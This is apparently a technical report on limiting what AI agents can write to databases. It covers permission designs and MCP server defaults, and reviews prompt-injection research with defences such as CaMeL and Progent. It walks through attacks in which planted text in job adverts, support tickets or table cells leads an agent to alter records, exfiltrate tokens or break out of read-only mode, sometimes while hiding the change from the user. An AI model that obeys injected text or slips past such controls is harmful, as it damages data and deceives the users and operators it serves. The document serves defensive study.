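Detection time is the hardest of the three numbers to control. If a problem starts at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the shop could lose 128,000 dollars in those 64 hours at the same rate. An attacker can inject an instruction not to report what the agent did, and a log helps only if somebody reads it and the agent cannot edit it. A daily budget limits the loss even if detection is slow. With a budget of 3,000 dollars per calendar day, the shop would lose at most 12,000 dollars over the same weekend, because the period includes parts of four days.

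Tight limits can block legitimate refunds. If a whole batch of lamps turns out to be faulty, the tool will reject the 21st valid claim in an hour. Someone then has to handle that refund by hand or raise the limit, perhaps in a hurry.

### When nobody knows in advance what the agent will need

Least privilege assumes that someone can say in advance what a job requires. NHIMG's *AI agent identity abuse exposes the limits of least privilege* argues that this assumption fails for agents, because they choose their tools and intermediate steps while they work. The shop, for example, cannot list next week's refunds. An administrator who must guess will probably grant too much access, to keep the agent from getting stuck.

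Text editors present the same problem because nobody knows at installation which files the user will open. One solution is to let the user's choice of a file grant access to that file only. The shop can likewise issue short-lived permissions for specific tasks. When the customer opens a chat about order 4127, the shop's software issues a permission to refund that order once, up to the amount paid, within the next 15 minutes. Between chats, the agent has no refund permission. The model must not be able to issue the permission itself, because a message could persuade it to issue a broader one.

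For some tasks, such as "Refund everyone we overcharged in March," the person asking does not know which rows will change until a query finds them. *VirtualSet* (Zhang, 2026) turns the result of such a query into a single-use permission. A later call may name any of the objects the query returned, but no others, and a separate policy decides which action is allowed. The permission can also depend on the evidence behind the selection. In one of Zhang's examples, a purchase order qualifies because its supplier's rating is 80 and the threshold is 70. If the rating rises to 90, the order still qualifies, but a policy tied to the recorded rating requires new approval.

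Zhang tested approvals against 40 controlled changes to procurement and laboratory data. The query returned the same objects after every change, so comparing the lists would have let all 40 approvals stand. The evidence check kept 22 and blocked 18. An ordinary SQL version gave the same totals, and Zhang accepts that a conventional application could make equivalent decisions by saving the result and rechecking the rows. These tests concern whether an old approval should still count. If the agent's search selects the wrong customers, the permission will cover them, which is a good reason for a person to read the list first.

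Saltzer and Schroeder noted that withdrawing access while someone is using it is difficult, because letting them finish may be unsafe and stopping them at once may disrupt the work. Permissions that expire raise the same problem. It hardly matters for a single refund, which is quick, but a batch of 5,000 needs a rule for what happens if the permission expires partway through.

For customer service, the shop can meet this objection by granting permissions as the agent needs them, instead of predicting them in advance. The objection is harder to answer for open-ended work such as the schema repair in the Supabase incident, where a separate copy of the database is the better protection.

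### When narrow operations add up

The other objection is that a long list of individually harmless operations can amount to broad authority. Suppose the agent may issue refunds and may also change the bank account that receives a customer's refunds. Each operation is reasonable alone, but an injected instruction could combine them to send a customer's money to a stranger. Clark and Wilson's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because the records stay consistent throughout.

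Saltzer and Schroeder describe how to determine whether a user called O'Hara has any way to access a certain file. One has to check his own permission, whether he can change the rule that keeps him out, whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on. An agent that can read a table of passwords fails this test even if its own role is narrow.

NHIMG recommends reviewing every permission as if the agent could combine it with the others at runtime. This is sound advice, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten operations make 45 pairs and 40 make 780, not counting longer sequences. The shop can reduce the work by giving each task its own short list of operations, so that a refund chat never includes the one for changing bank accounts. It can also apply a single budget to all operations that move money. Otherwise, 30 operations capped at $6,000 each have a combined limit of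 $180,000.

These measures keep the total finite but do not show that every combination is harmless. The objection is strongest when developers keep adding tools to one agent until it can do nearly anything SQL could, one row at a time.

### Current guidance

OWASP, a community known for ranking software security risks, publishes two lists that bear on agents. One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). Two of its entries, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Identity and Privilege Abuse", restate the older ideas. Fidelis Security, a vendor, illustrates tool misuse with a support bot that should only look up order history but can also issue refunds, because its token grants more access than the task needs. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes a case of identity abuse in which a low-privilege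 agent passes plausible instructions to a high-privilege one, a two-model version of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

The agentic list also introduces "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting only the autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. This goes a little further than least privilege. For example, an agent that needs permission to issue refunds may still have to ask a person before issuing each one.

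OWASP (2026) updated its broader list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, in September 2026. Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. This was the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, though such data can't show how often agents with broad permissions cause no harm. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and putting enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

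NIST, the US standards agency, includes least privilege in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. The control applies to users and to processes that act for them, so it covers AI agents even though it doesn't mention them.

In May 2026, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies involved, lists privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the risks. Summaries differ on how restrictive the guidance is. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks. *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing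 Agentic AI Systems*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, describes a gradual rollout that starts with lower-risk tasks. Under the stricter reading, a shop should probably not let agents write to its orders table at all. Under A&O Shearman's reading, it could start with small refunds and extend the agent's authority later.

The NCSC separately advises reducing both the risk and the impact of prompt injection, because no product will remove the risk completely. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The shop can apply this test to its loss ceiling, which is 6,000 dollars if someone notices within three hours, or 128,000 dollars if nobody looks until Monday.

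## Write interfaces from open SQL to single-purpose operations

When a company connects an agent to a database through a ready-made product, the product partly determines what the agent is allowed to do. The documentation shows what each product permits and its default settings. It can't show how many customers configure the product well, and most of the companies that write it have a commercial interest.

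The table lists six designs, from the one that leaves most to the model to the one that leaves least.

| Interface | Who composes the statement | What checks it | Largest change from one call | What the developer builds and maintains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL under an administrator role | The model | Constraints, which the role can drop | Everything in the database | A connection |
| SQL under a narrow role | The model | Grants, row-level security and constraints | Every row and column the role may change | Roles, grants, views and row policies |
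| SQL behind a filter | The model | A parser or denylist, then the role's permissions | Anything that passes both | Filter rules as well as a role |
| Create, update and delete calls on configured entities | A program, from the fields the model names | A configuration file, then the database | One row, plus any that the database changes with it | The configuration, and views for complex reads |
| Parameterised statements | The developer | Limits on each value, then the database | Every row the fixed statement can match | One statement and description per task |
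| Stored procedures or business operations | The developer | The procedure's own checks, then the constraints | Whatever the procedure's code can do | Code and tests for each operation |

### SQL under an administrator role

Google Cloud runs an MCP server for Cloud SQL, its hosted database service. According to its *MCP Tools Reference*, the server's `execute_sql` tool accepts any valid statement, including DDL and permission grants, and one call can contain several statements. The tool has a 30-second timeout and cuts off responses above 10 MB. Neither limit offers much protection, since dropping a table usually takes far less than 30 seconds and returns almost nothing.

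The database user behind a call determines what it can change. If that user lacks the proper roles, the tool's troubleshooting advice suggests granting them with another tool, `update_user`, and gives `cloudsqlsuperuser` as an example. This advice is reasonable for a person, but an agent that receives it could use it to get past a refusal if the caller is allowed to manage database users. Google Cloud also offers `execute_sql_readonly`, a separate tool for read-only statements.

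Broad connections are attractive because they take almost no work to set up. Bytebase's *Oracle MCP Server* claims that nobody creates a narrow account for each agent before a five-minute setup, and that teams paste in the connection they already have, often an administrator's. Bytebase gives no figures and sells software that controls database access, but the claim is plausible because Kaya and colleagues got superuser connections from vendors' quickstart instructions.

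With this kind of access, an agent can issue the lamp refund in four lines:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + 30.00 WHERE order_id = 4127;
INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount) VALUES (4127, 30.00);
COMMIT;
```

These lines are correct, but the database would also have accepted them without the ledger entry or with an extra line that dropped the refunds table.

### SQL under a narrow role

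The model can go on writing SQL while the database limits what that SQL reaches. Suppose the shop's software creates a temporary role for each support chat, such as `chat_881`, and makes it a member of a role named `refund_agent`. It also writes `chat_881` into the `handled_by` column of the customer's order. The shop then needs these rules:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (order_id, status, paid, refunded, handled_by),
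      UPDATE (refunded)
   ON orders TO refund_agent;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY see_own ON orders FOR SELECT TO refund_agent
  USING (handled_by = current_user);

CREATE POLICY refund_own ON orders FOR UPDATE TO refund_agent
  USING (handled_by = current_user AND status = 'delivered')
  WITH CHECK (handled_by = current_user AND refunded <= 50.00);
```

The GRANT lets the agent read five columns and change one. The policies, which follow the pattern in PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, limit which rows it can access. PostgreSQL tests the USING expression against each existing row and the WITH CHECK expression against the row as it would look after the change. These tests apply to any SQL the model writes, so an UPDATE with no WHERE clause can change only the orders assigned to this chat.

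An attempt to refund somebody else's order changes no rows but doesn't raise an error. In PostgreSQL's own example, a user who tries to change another user's record gets the reply `UPDATE 0`. An agent that overlooks the zero may tell the customer that the refund is on its way. A refund total above 50 euros does raise an error, because it fails the `WITH CHECK` expression.

A model that writes SQL can change a session setting, so it isn't safe to store the customer's number in one and compare each order with it, although that would be simpler. *Safe data access*, from the agent-framework company Agno, gives a similar warning about a setting that makes PostgreSQL sessions read-only. The setting blocks ordinary writes, but it is only a session default, and ownership and grants set the real boundary.

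The rules above have two gaps. WITH CHECK tests only the new version of the row, so the agent can reset the refund total to zero, which hides an earlier refund and allows another. The rules also don't require the agent to write the ledger entry. The shop could close both gaps with a trigger, which is code that the database runs whenever a row changes.

Policies can also block legitimate changes. In *Clarifying docs on nuance of select and update policies*, a PostgreSQL discussion thread, a developer describes an UPDATE meant to mark a row as deleted that failed with `WHERE id = 1` but succeeded with `WHERE true`. With the narrower clause, PostgreSQL also required the changed row to remain visible under the policy for reading. The shop would have this problem if it hid fully refunded orders from the agent, because the final refund would make the order invisible to it. An agent that retries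 after errors could end up running a broader statement than its first one.

Keeping a role narrow takes some care. Row-level security does not cover TRUNCATE, so the shop must withhold that privilege separately. Once the shop turns row-level security on, other programs that read the orders table also need policies, or their queries will return no rows. Superusers and, normally, the table's owner are exempt. A role has its own grants, those of the roles it belongs to, and everything granted to PUBLIC, which means every role (PostgreSQL). One forgotten grant to PUBLIC can therefore widen every narrow role in the database.

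### SQL behind a filter

Some servers inspect the model's SQL before passing it on. One of them, oraclemcp, classifies each statement sent to an Oracle database. It starts in read-only mode, requires a higher level for writes, and asks for confirmation after a preview. According to the project, Oracle's own server relies instead on database grants, so a single wrong grant can let a write through. But a single wrong classification can do the same harm if the grants behind the filter are broad, so a filter makes most sense in front of a role with narrow permissions.

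Classifying SQL is hard because a statement can contain another statement. Bytebase gives this example for Oracle:

```sql
BEGIN EXECUTE IMMEDIATE 'DROP TABLE orders'; END;
```

A parser treats this as one block of procedural code containing some text. A filter that blocks only statements beginning with DROP would let it through, but one that allows only statements beginning with SELECT would block it. Even a SELECT statement can write, because in PostgreSQL it can call a function that changes data. To classify SELECT statements correctly, the filter needs a record of what every function in the database does, and someone has to update that record when a developer adds a function.

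Like MySQL, Oracle databases commit DDL immediately, so oraclemcp's default of rolling changes back can't restore a dropped table, and the tool has to detect a DROP statement before running it.

### Calls on configured entities

With Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, the model names an entity and some fields, and a program composes the SQL in the same way every time. The server does not accept SQL from the model. An entity is a table, view or stored procedure that the developer exposes in a configuration file, which also specifies the database connection and the permissions on each entity (Microsoft, 2026).

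For the lamp refund, the model would call `update_record` with the entity `Orders`, the key 4127 and a new value for `refunded`. Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server* states that updates and deletions require the row's primary key, the value that identifies it. Each call therefore names one row, and the model can't target the whole table by omitting a WHERE clause. The database may still change other rows, for example if deleting a customer automatically deletes her orders. The server has no tools for DDL.

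This interface is a poor fit for refunds because `update_record` replaces a value instead of adding to it. To refund 30 euros to a customer who has already received 10, the model has to read the 10, add 30 and write 40. If another refund arrives between the read and the write, one of the two totals overwrites the other. The server also caches reads by default, so the 10 may already be out of date. The ledger entry needs a separate `create_record` call, and a failure between the two calls leaves the books wrong. Changing a delivery address has none of these problems, since the new address should replace the old one.

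In the server's configuration, a developer can let a role read `Orders` and update only the refund field, and the server hides the rest. Nixon, a program manager at Microsoft, points out that this requires no change to the database's own security. But if the server's database login has broad permissions, anyone who obtains that login can use them by connecting directly to the database.

### Parameterised statements

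Google's Model Context Protocol Toolbox for Databases, or MCP Toolbox, lets a developer write a statement with numbered gaps. A refund tool might use this one:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + $2
 WHERE order_id = $1 AND customer_id = $3
   AND refunded + $2 <= 50.00;
```

The model supplies the order number and the amount. MCP Toolbox can take the customer number from the user's sign-in token, so the model never supplies it. The developer can set a minimum and a maximum for each number the model supplies. A maximum limits only a single call, so the last line of the statement limits the running total. The minimum for the amount needs to be above zero, or the model could lower the total by passing a negative amount.

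Values passed through the numbered placeholders cannot become SQL. But the tool type described in MCP Toolbox's *postgres-sql* also accepts template parameters, which it inserts into the statement itself. These can change table and column names and, according to the documentation, make SQL injection easier. If a developer lets the model fill in a table name without a list of allowed values, the model regains much of the freedom that the fixed statement removed.

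MCP Toolbox also includes prebuilt tools that run arbitrary SQL. According to its documentation, these are typically safe only with a developer in the loop, and letting a model run arbitrary queries in production is "highly dangerous". Google Cloud's managed `execute_sql` tool offers the same capability, so Google's advice about production differs between its products.

### A refund procedure with its own checks

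A stored procedure is code that lives in the database and runs when a program calls it. It can examine the order before deciding whether to change it, and write the ledger entry in the same transaction. In PostgreSQL, the refund could be a function, which is a kind of stored code that returns a result:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION shop.refund_order(p_order int, p_amount numeric, p_key text)
RETURNS text LANGUAGE plpgsql
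SECURITY DEFINER SET search_path = shop, pg_temp
AS $$
DECLARE o record;
BEGIN
  -- Ownership: is this order assigned to this chat?
  SELECT status, paid, refunded INTO o FROM orders
   WHERE order_id = p_order AND handled_by = session_user
     FOR UPDATE;
  IF NOT FOUND THEN RAISE EXCEPTION 'order not in this chat'; END IF;

  -- Idempotency: has this exact request already succeeded?
  IF EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM refunds WHERE request_key = p_key
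             AND order_id = p_order AND amount = p_amount)
  THEN RETURN 'already refunded'; END IF;

  -- Status and amount
  IF (o.status = 'delivered' AND p_amount > 0
      AND o.refunded + p_amount <= o.paid
      AND o.refunded + p_amount <= 50.00) IS NOT TRUE
  THEN RAISE EXCEPTION 'refund not allowed'; END IF;

  INSERT INTO refunds (request_key, order_id, amount)
  VALUES (p_key, p_order, p_amount);
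  UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + p_amount
   WHERE order_id = p_order;
  RETURN 'refunded';
END $$;

REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION shop.refund_order FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION shop.refund_order TO refund_agent;
```

The function first looks for the order among those assigned to the chat and locks it, so a second call for the same order waits. It then looks for the idempotency key, an identifier that makes a repeated call harmless. If the refund commits but the connection fails before the agent gets the answer, the agent tries again with the same key, and the function returns the existing refund instead of issuing another. `request_key` must be the primary key of the refunds table, so no two refunds can share a key.

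The tool should take the key from the customer's claim, because a model that generates a new key for every attempt would defeat the check. The 50-euro limit on the running total would still apply, but the customer could get 40 euros for a 20-euro lamp.

With this function in place, the shop can revoke the agent's permission to update the orders table. It should also not give the model a tool that accepts arbitrary SQL, because one SELECT can call the function for every order the agent can read. Each call would go through the checks, but the model would choose the keys and could issue many refunds in one statement. The tool should send one fixed call and let the model fill in only the order and the amount.

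The function is about 30 lines long, and every other kind of change, such as a cancellation, would need one of its own.

### Procedures that run with their owner's rights

PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* page describes two security modes. A function runs with its caller's permissions under SECURITY INVOKER, the default, and with its owner's under SECURITY DEFINER. Cockroach Labs, whose database has the same modes, explains that in the default mode a caller needs privileges on every object the function uses. The refund agent would then need UPDATE on the orders table, and it could bypass the function if it also had a tool that runs open SQL. SECURITY DEFINER avoids this, but a badly written function could let the agent do anything the owner can.

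Suppose an administrator creates `refund_order` while logged in as a superuser and leaves out the test on `handled_by`. Row-level security does not apply to superusers, so the function can refund any order in the shop. The agent's own role can still read only one order, and a review of its grants would not reveal the problem. This is Hardy's confused deputy, with the function in place of the compiler. A function that accepts SQL as text and executes it would be worse, because it would give the agent open SQL with the owner's rights.

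An attacker can also exploit the way PostgreSQL looks up names. When code mentions `refunds` without naming its schema (the part of the database that contains it), PostgreSQL searches a list of schemas. A caller who controls that list and can create objects may get the function to use their own `refunds` instead. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends fixing the list inside the function, with the schema for temporary objects last, and revoking the permission that lets every database user run the function. The refund function does both. CYBERTEC also recommends that untrusted users not be able to create objects in any schema, which the shop has to arrange separately. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* calls tight control over who can define objects the strongest protection, since anyone who can define functions may plant code that a more powerful user later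 runs.

The shop can reduce the damage from a mistake by making the function's owner a role that cannot log in and has few permissions. This role could read the two tables, update the refund column and add ledger entries. If a developer forgot a check, the function might refund the wrong order, but it couldn't drop the table. Because this role would not own the orders table, it would need its own row policy. That policy could repeat the test on `session_user`, the role that logged in.

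Procedures exposed through SQL MCP Server need the same attention. According to Dema's *Azure SQL* setup guide, the tool that runs stored procedures carries out whatever is in the procedure, regardless of read and write grants. An agent with only read permission on every table can therefore still delete old orders if an exposed procedure does so.

### Shipped defaults

Supabase, the host in the July 2026 incident, offers an MCP server with tools for running SQL and changing the schema. According to Supabase, if the developer adds no options to the server's address, the agent can reach every project in the organisation. Adding `project_ref` limits the agent to one project, and `read_only=true` runs its queries as a read-only database user. Supabase recommends both options, and its dashboard includes them when it generates an address. Only the storage tools are off by default, to keep the number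 of tools down.

Developers who register their own application with Supabase must currently give it write access to every available scope, even if they plan to use read-only mode. A coding agent that can edit its own settings file could presumably remove `read_only=true` from the server's address and write to the database. Supabase advises against connecting the server to production.

SQLcl, Oracle's command-line program for its databases, includes an MCP server. In *AI tips for getting started with Oracle Database*, Smith (2025) warns that an agent can use it to drop tables, create users and grant roles, as well as run queries. By default, the agent can reach every connection the developer has saved in SQLcl or its companion editor extension (Smith, 2026). Pointing the server to a separate store of connections avoids this.

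SQLcl starts in a restricted mode, level 4, and Oracle (2025) added a level 0 that removes the restrictions. The levels limit only SQLcl's own commands, such as the one that saves output to a file, so they don't replace database permissions. Oracle recommends using an account with minimal permissions, and a cleaned-up, read-only copy instead of direct access to production.

Data API builder includes SQL MCP Server, which Microsoft turns on by default. A company that already uses Data API builder gets a working MCP server when it upgrades to version 1.7. Every configured entity is included unless the developer excludes it, and all the tools are available where the role's permissions allow. The company may have set those permissions before it considered agents. If its website lets an employee role delete orders, an agent running under that role can delete them too. Microsoft suggests disabling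 `delete_record` in production to prevent data loss, but the company has to do this itself.

Supabase and Oracle ship servers that can write to databases, but advise customers not to connect them to production databases. The advice is sound, and it also protects the vendors if something goes wrong, while the easy setup attracts customers.

### Credentials

A separate database identity for the agent lets the shop narrow the agent's permissions without affecting employees. It also makes the logs clearer. SQLcl records each interaction in a log table and adds a comment to the model's queries, but if the table belongs to the agent's account, the agent can delete the entries. Bytebase points out that when all agents share one account, the database's audit log can't show which agent ran a DELETE or for whom. The temporary role for each chat solves this, but it requires creating and removing thousands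 of roles.

An agent can also use the permissions of the person who made the request, so that it can't do anything that person couldn't. Google Cloud's `execute_sql` can run as the caller's own database user, and Supabase's server works with the developer's permissions. But a developer may be allowed to drop every table, and an injected instruction could make the agent do that during a task that only required reading a support ticket. Supabase warns against giving its server to customers for this reason. A customer usually has no database account, so the shop has to check her identity in its own software, as it does when MCP Toolbox fills in the customer number.

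The agent should have only the permissions that both its own role and the requesting user have. In the refund function, the grant to `refund_agent` limits the kind of change, and `handled_by` limits that change to one customer's order. Even an administrator who opens a support chat would therefore get only a refund from the agent.

Credentials also differ in how long they work. Oracle's *Security Considerations* recommends short-lived access tokens, a vault for database passwords, and no credentials in configuration files or code. If PocketOS's token had expired after an hour, the copy the agent found in an unrelated file would probably have been useless. But expiry does little to prevent misuse of a token that is still valid, since the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

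Agno recommends separate connections for reading and writing. In its example, an analyst agent can only read, an engineer agent can write to its own schema, and a leader agent with no database access passes requests to both. An agent with both connections can read an injected instruction through one and act on it through the other. Dividing the connections between agents helps only if the leader does not pass the instruction to the engineer, so the engineer still needs narrow permissions.

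### Whether generated SQL belongs in production

Besides arguing that generated SQL is difficult to test, Nixon calls having a person approve every query "unrealistic and impractical". The reviewer would have to know both the data and SQL, and tired reviewers approve mistakes. Constant review also removes much of the benefit of using an agent. He adds that when a generated query is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model, the developer, the database administrator or the user is responsible.

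His argument is mainly about wrong answers. He thinks thoughtful security policies can mostly solve the problem of agents that delete databases, which comes close to endorsing SQL under a narrow role. Writes through Microsoft's product also still depend on the model's judgement. Its query builder always produces the same SQL for the same request, but the model can request the wrong order. The post promotes that product, which is free and open source but gives companies another reason to keep their data in Microsoft's databases.

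The best argument for SQL is that nobody can build a tool for every task. Suppose a courier loses a van, and the shop has to mark 212 orders as lost, except those that customers had already collected. In SQL, this is one UPDATE that uses both the orders table and the courier's list, and it succeeds or fails as a whole. With `update_record`, the agent has to make up to 212 calls, and it may name the wrong order in any of them or stop halfway. Limiting each call to one row is safer for a single refund, but not obviously safer for a job like this. A developer could write a procedure for lost vans, though the shop may never need it again.

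Every extra tool also gives the model another description to read. *Microsoft Brings SQL to the Agentic Era With SQL MCP Server* describes how these descriptions fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, and leave less room for reasoning. MCPg, a server for PostgreSQL, advertises 254 tools. Microsoft's server has a small fixed set, however many tables the database has. This moves much of the work into the configuration file and into views, which are needed to combine tables because the read tool cannot.

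Nixon accepts generated SQL for development, where there is no production data, and for exploring data with questions that no predefined operation covers. The lost van fits neither case because it requires a one-off change to production. His objection to review is weaker here than for daily queries, because an engineer who knows the tables can read one UPDATE and compare its row count with the courier's list before allowing the change. Refunds arrive every day and follow the same rules, so the shop has good reason to write the procedure for them.

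## Security research on injected instructions that reach the database

An AI support agent has to read what customers write, so anyone who can fill in a field it reads can try to give it instructions. If the agent can also change data, those instructions can lead it to commit a write to the database.

Suppose a person with no database account types instructions for a database change into a web form, and the application stores the text safely with a parameterised query. Days later, an employee asks the agent to go through the new tickets. The agent's tool returns the stored text, which joins the employee's request and the developers' prompt in the model's input. The model follows the instructions in the stored text and produces a tool call, and the database commits the change because the agent's role has permission. The logs record the agent's role, and perhaps the employee, but not the person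 who wrote the text.

### A job advert that changed another user's record

For *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues built a small job marketplace to test such attacks. Users posted jobs through a form and asked a chatbot about them. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and LangChain, a library that connects models to other software. The chatbot's database login could run any statement on every table.

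Pedro and colleagues found that a chatbot using LangChain's standard prompt would change or delete records for anyone who asked. They then added a rule to the prompt that allowed only SELECT. The rule stopped a crude request to drop a table, but a more elaborate request succeeded in all 30 runs.

In another test, the researchers hid an instruction in the description of a job advert. When a user asked about the available jobs, the chatbot read the description, replaced another user's email address with the attacker's, and then answered the question without mentioning that advert. This also worked in all 30 runs. The attack required the version of the chatbot that can run several queries per question. A simpler version ran one query and then answered, so it could not write to the database after reading the advert.

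Pedro and colleagues could not reproduce this attack on GPT-4. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address but revealed the attack in their answers. These results are weak evidence about current models, but a login with too many permissions is just as dangerous today. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) revisits the attack and notes that the attacker doesn't need to write SQL because a plain-language request is enough.

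The 2023 paper proposes four fixes:

- narrower database permissions
- rewriting each query so that it covers only permitted rows
- a second model that looks for injected instructions
- loading the user's data into the prompt in advance, so that the model needs no query

### Support tickets and Supabase's service role

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from the security company General Analysis in which a developer asks the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets through Supabase's MCP server. The server connects as `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security. One ticket contains an instruction to copy a private table of access tokens into a new message on that ticket, where the attacker can read them.

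The write in this attack was an INSERT into a table meant for messages. A limit on the number of rows would not have stopped it, because the harm came from what the new row contained. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, which in this case was the INSERT. An attacker who only wants to corrupt or delete records needs just untrusted text and an agent with write permission.

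Supabase responded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that row-level security remains in force. But some roles are exempt from row-level security, and Supabase concedes that the server had higher privileges in this case. The company had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Both reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

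Read-only mode is a stronger fix. According to Supabase, it runs SQL as a read-only database user and disables the server's other tools for making changes, including those that apply migrations and merge branches. The agent then cannot write the tokens into the ticket, but it can still read them and could show them to the wrong person in an answer.

### A read-only mode that a query could end

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw in the PostgreSQL server that Anthropic published as a reference implementation of MCP. The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, then rolled the transaction back. But the library that sent the query accepted several statements in one string, so the model's text could end the transaction early and the remaining statements would run without the read-only restriction.

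A database role without write permission would have blocked those statements, and Datadog recommends one in any case. Such a role would not have solved a smaller problem. Because the server reused connections, one caller could change a session setting, such as the time limit on queries, and make other callers' queries fail. The patched server accepts only one statement per call and discards the connection afterwards.

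The patch was slow to reach users. A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release, and Datadog reported it again in April 2025 with a patch. Zed Industries, which maintains its own copy of the server, released the fix the same day it received the patch. Anthropic corrected its source code at the end of May and archived the project the same day, but the packaged version that developers install stayed unpatched. In August, that package had about 21,000 downloads a week.

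Another MCP database server had a similar flaw. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), a vulnerability database entry, describes a way to bypass that server's read-only mode and rates the severity at 8.1 out of 10.

### Planted SQL in six data agents

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested six data agents, which answer business questions by writing SQL and, in most cases, Python. Four were open source, and two were commercial services from Databricks and Google's BigQuery. The study ran 3,075 tests using 350 attacks.

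In the attack closest to a database write, the attacker plants SQL in a table cell or column comment, where the agent may copy it into its next query. The study tried 25 versions on each system. Between 0 and 48 percent succeeded on the open-source agents, 24 percent on BigQuery and none on Databricks. The researchers also tested one of the open-source agents, DB-GPT, with different models. The success rate was 24 percent with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, 44 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48 percent with GPT-5.2. Twenty-five attacks per model are too few to rank the models reliably, but some attacks succeeded with each of them.

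For these figures, Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a successful attack, even one confined to a single answer, and the agents' job was to do analysis, not update records. The figures therefore don't show how often attacks changed rows.

Among other weaknesses, Wang and colleagues identify the use of a shared database account with more permissions than the person asking. The Databricks agent often cited a policy when it refused an attack, and they recommend keeping policy instructions in the model's context throughout a session. But Databricks' permission system also limited the agent, and outside testers cannot tell how much the instructions and the permissions each contributed.

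DB-GPT gives clearer evidence for controls outside the model. It runs generated code in a container, an isolated environment on the host machine. Some attacks took control of the agent, but none affected anything outside the container. On each of the other three open-source agents, some attacks reached the host machine or the network.

### Separating the reader from the writer

A system that handles customer complaints has to process untrusted text, which may contain injected instructions. One solution is to use two models. A quarantined model reads the complaint and has no tools. A privileged model decides what to do and can call tools, but never sees the complaint. The quarantined model should return only fixed fields, such as an amount and a type of damage from a list, because free text could carry an injected instruction to the privileged model.

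CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a program, before the agent has opened any untrusted data. For a refund, the program might look like this:

```
order  = get_order(4127)
note   = read_note(order)
amount = extract_amount(note)      # quarantined model
refund_order(order.id, amount)
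```

An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. The note can affect the amount, but it can't add a line to the program or change the order number. Because the amount carries the note's label, the shop can require a person to approve any amount that came from a note.

Supabase suggests CaMeL to companies that run the whole system themselves, including the model. Its main drawback is that the program has to be written before the agent sees the data. CaMeL therefore suits refunds, which always follow similar steps, but not a request such as "do whatever the supplier's email says".

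### Rules on each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent as it is and place a check between it and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments:

```
allow refund_order when order_id = 4127 and amount <= 30
```

Ordinary code compares every call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A separate forbid rule overrides an allow rule.

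Writing rules for every request by hand would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information. A hostile note could therefore cause the model to loosen the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection and adds that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete.

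The current version of Progent addresses the loosening with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules is stricter than another. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent automatically accepts a new policy P′ only when:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Lowering the refund limit from 30 to 20 euros meets this condition, but adding another order does not and therefore needs approval. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, 6 percent of proposed changes needed approval, which is probably few enough for a person to review. The solver gives no protection if that person approves everything.

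Progent works best with constrained write operations. A tool that accepts arbitrary SQL has only one argument, the statement itself. A rule can do little more than match patterns in that text, which has the same problems as filtering SQL.

### Protection and lost tasks

Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some of the data it reads contains injected instructions. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even when it automatically approved every loosening of the rules. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

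*SecureClaw* (2026) compares both defences on the same AgentDojo cases. Its results may understate how well either defence works, because the paper presents a competing system and uses adapted versions of the original code. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tests CaMeL on newly generated attacks.

| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Progent | 1.0%, against 39.9% without it | About as many as without it |
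| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
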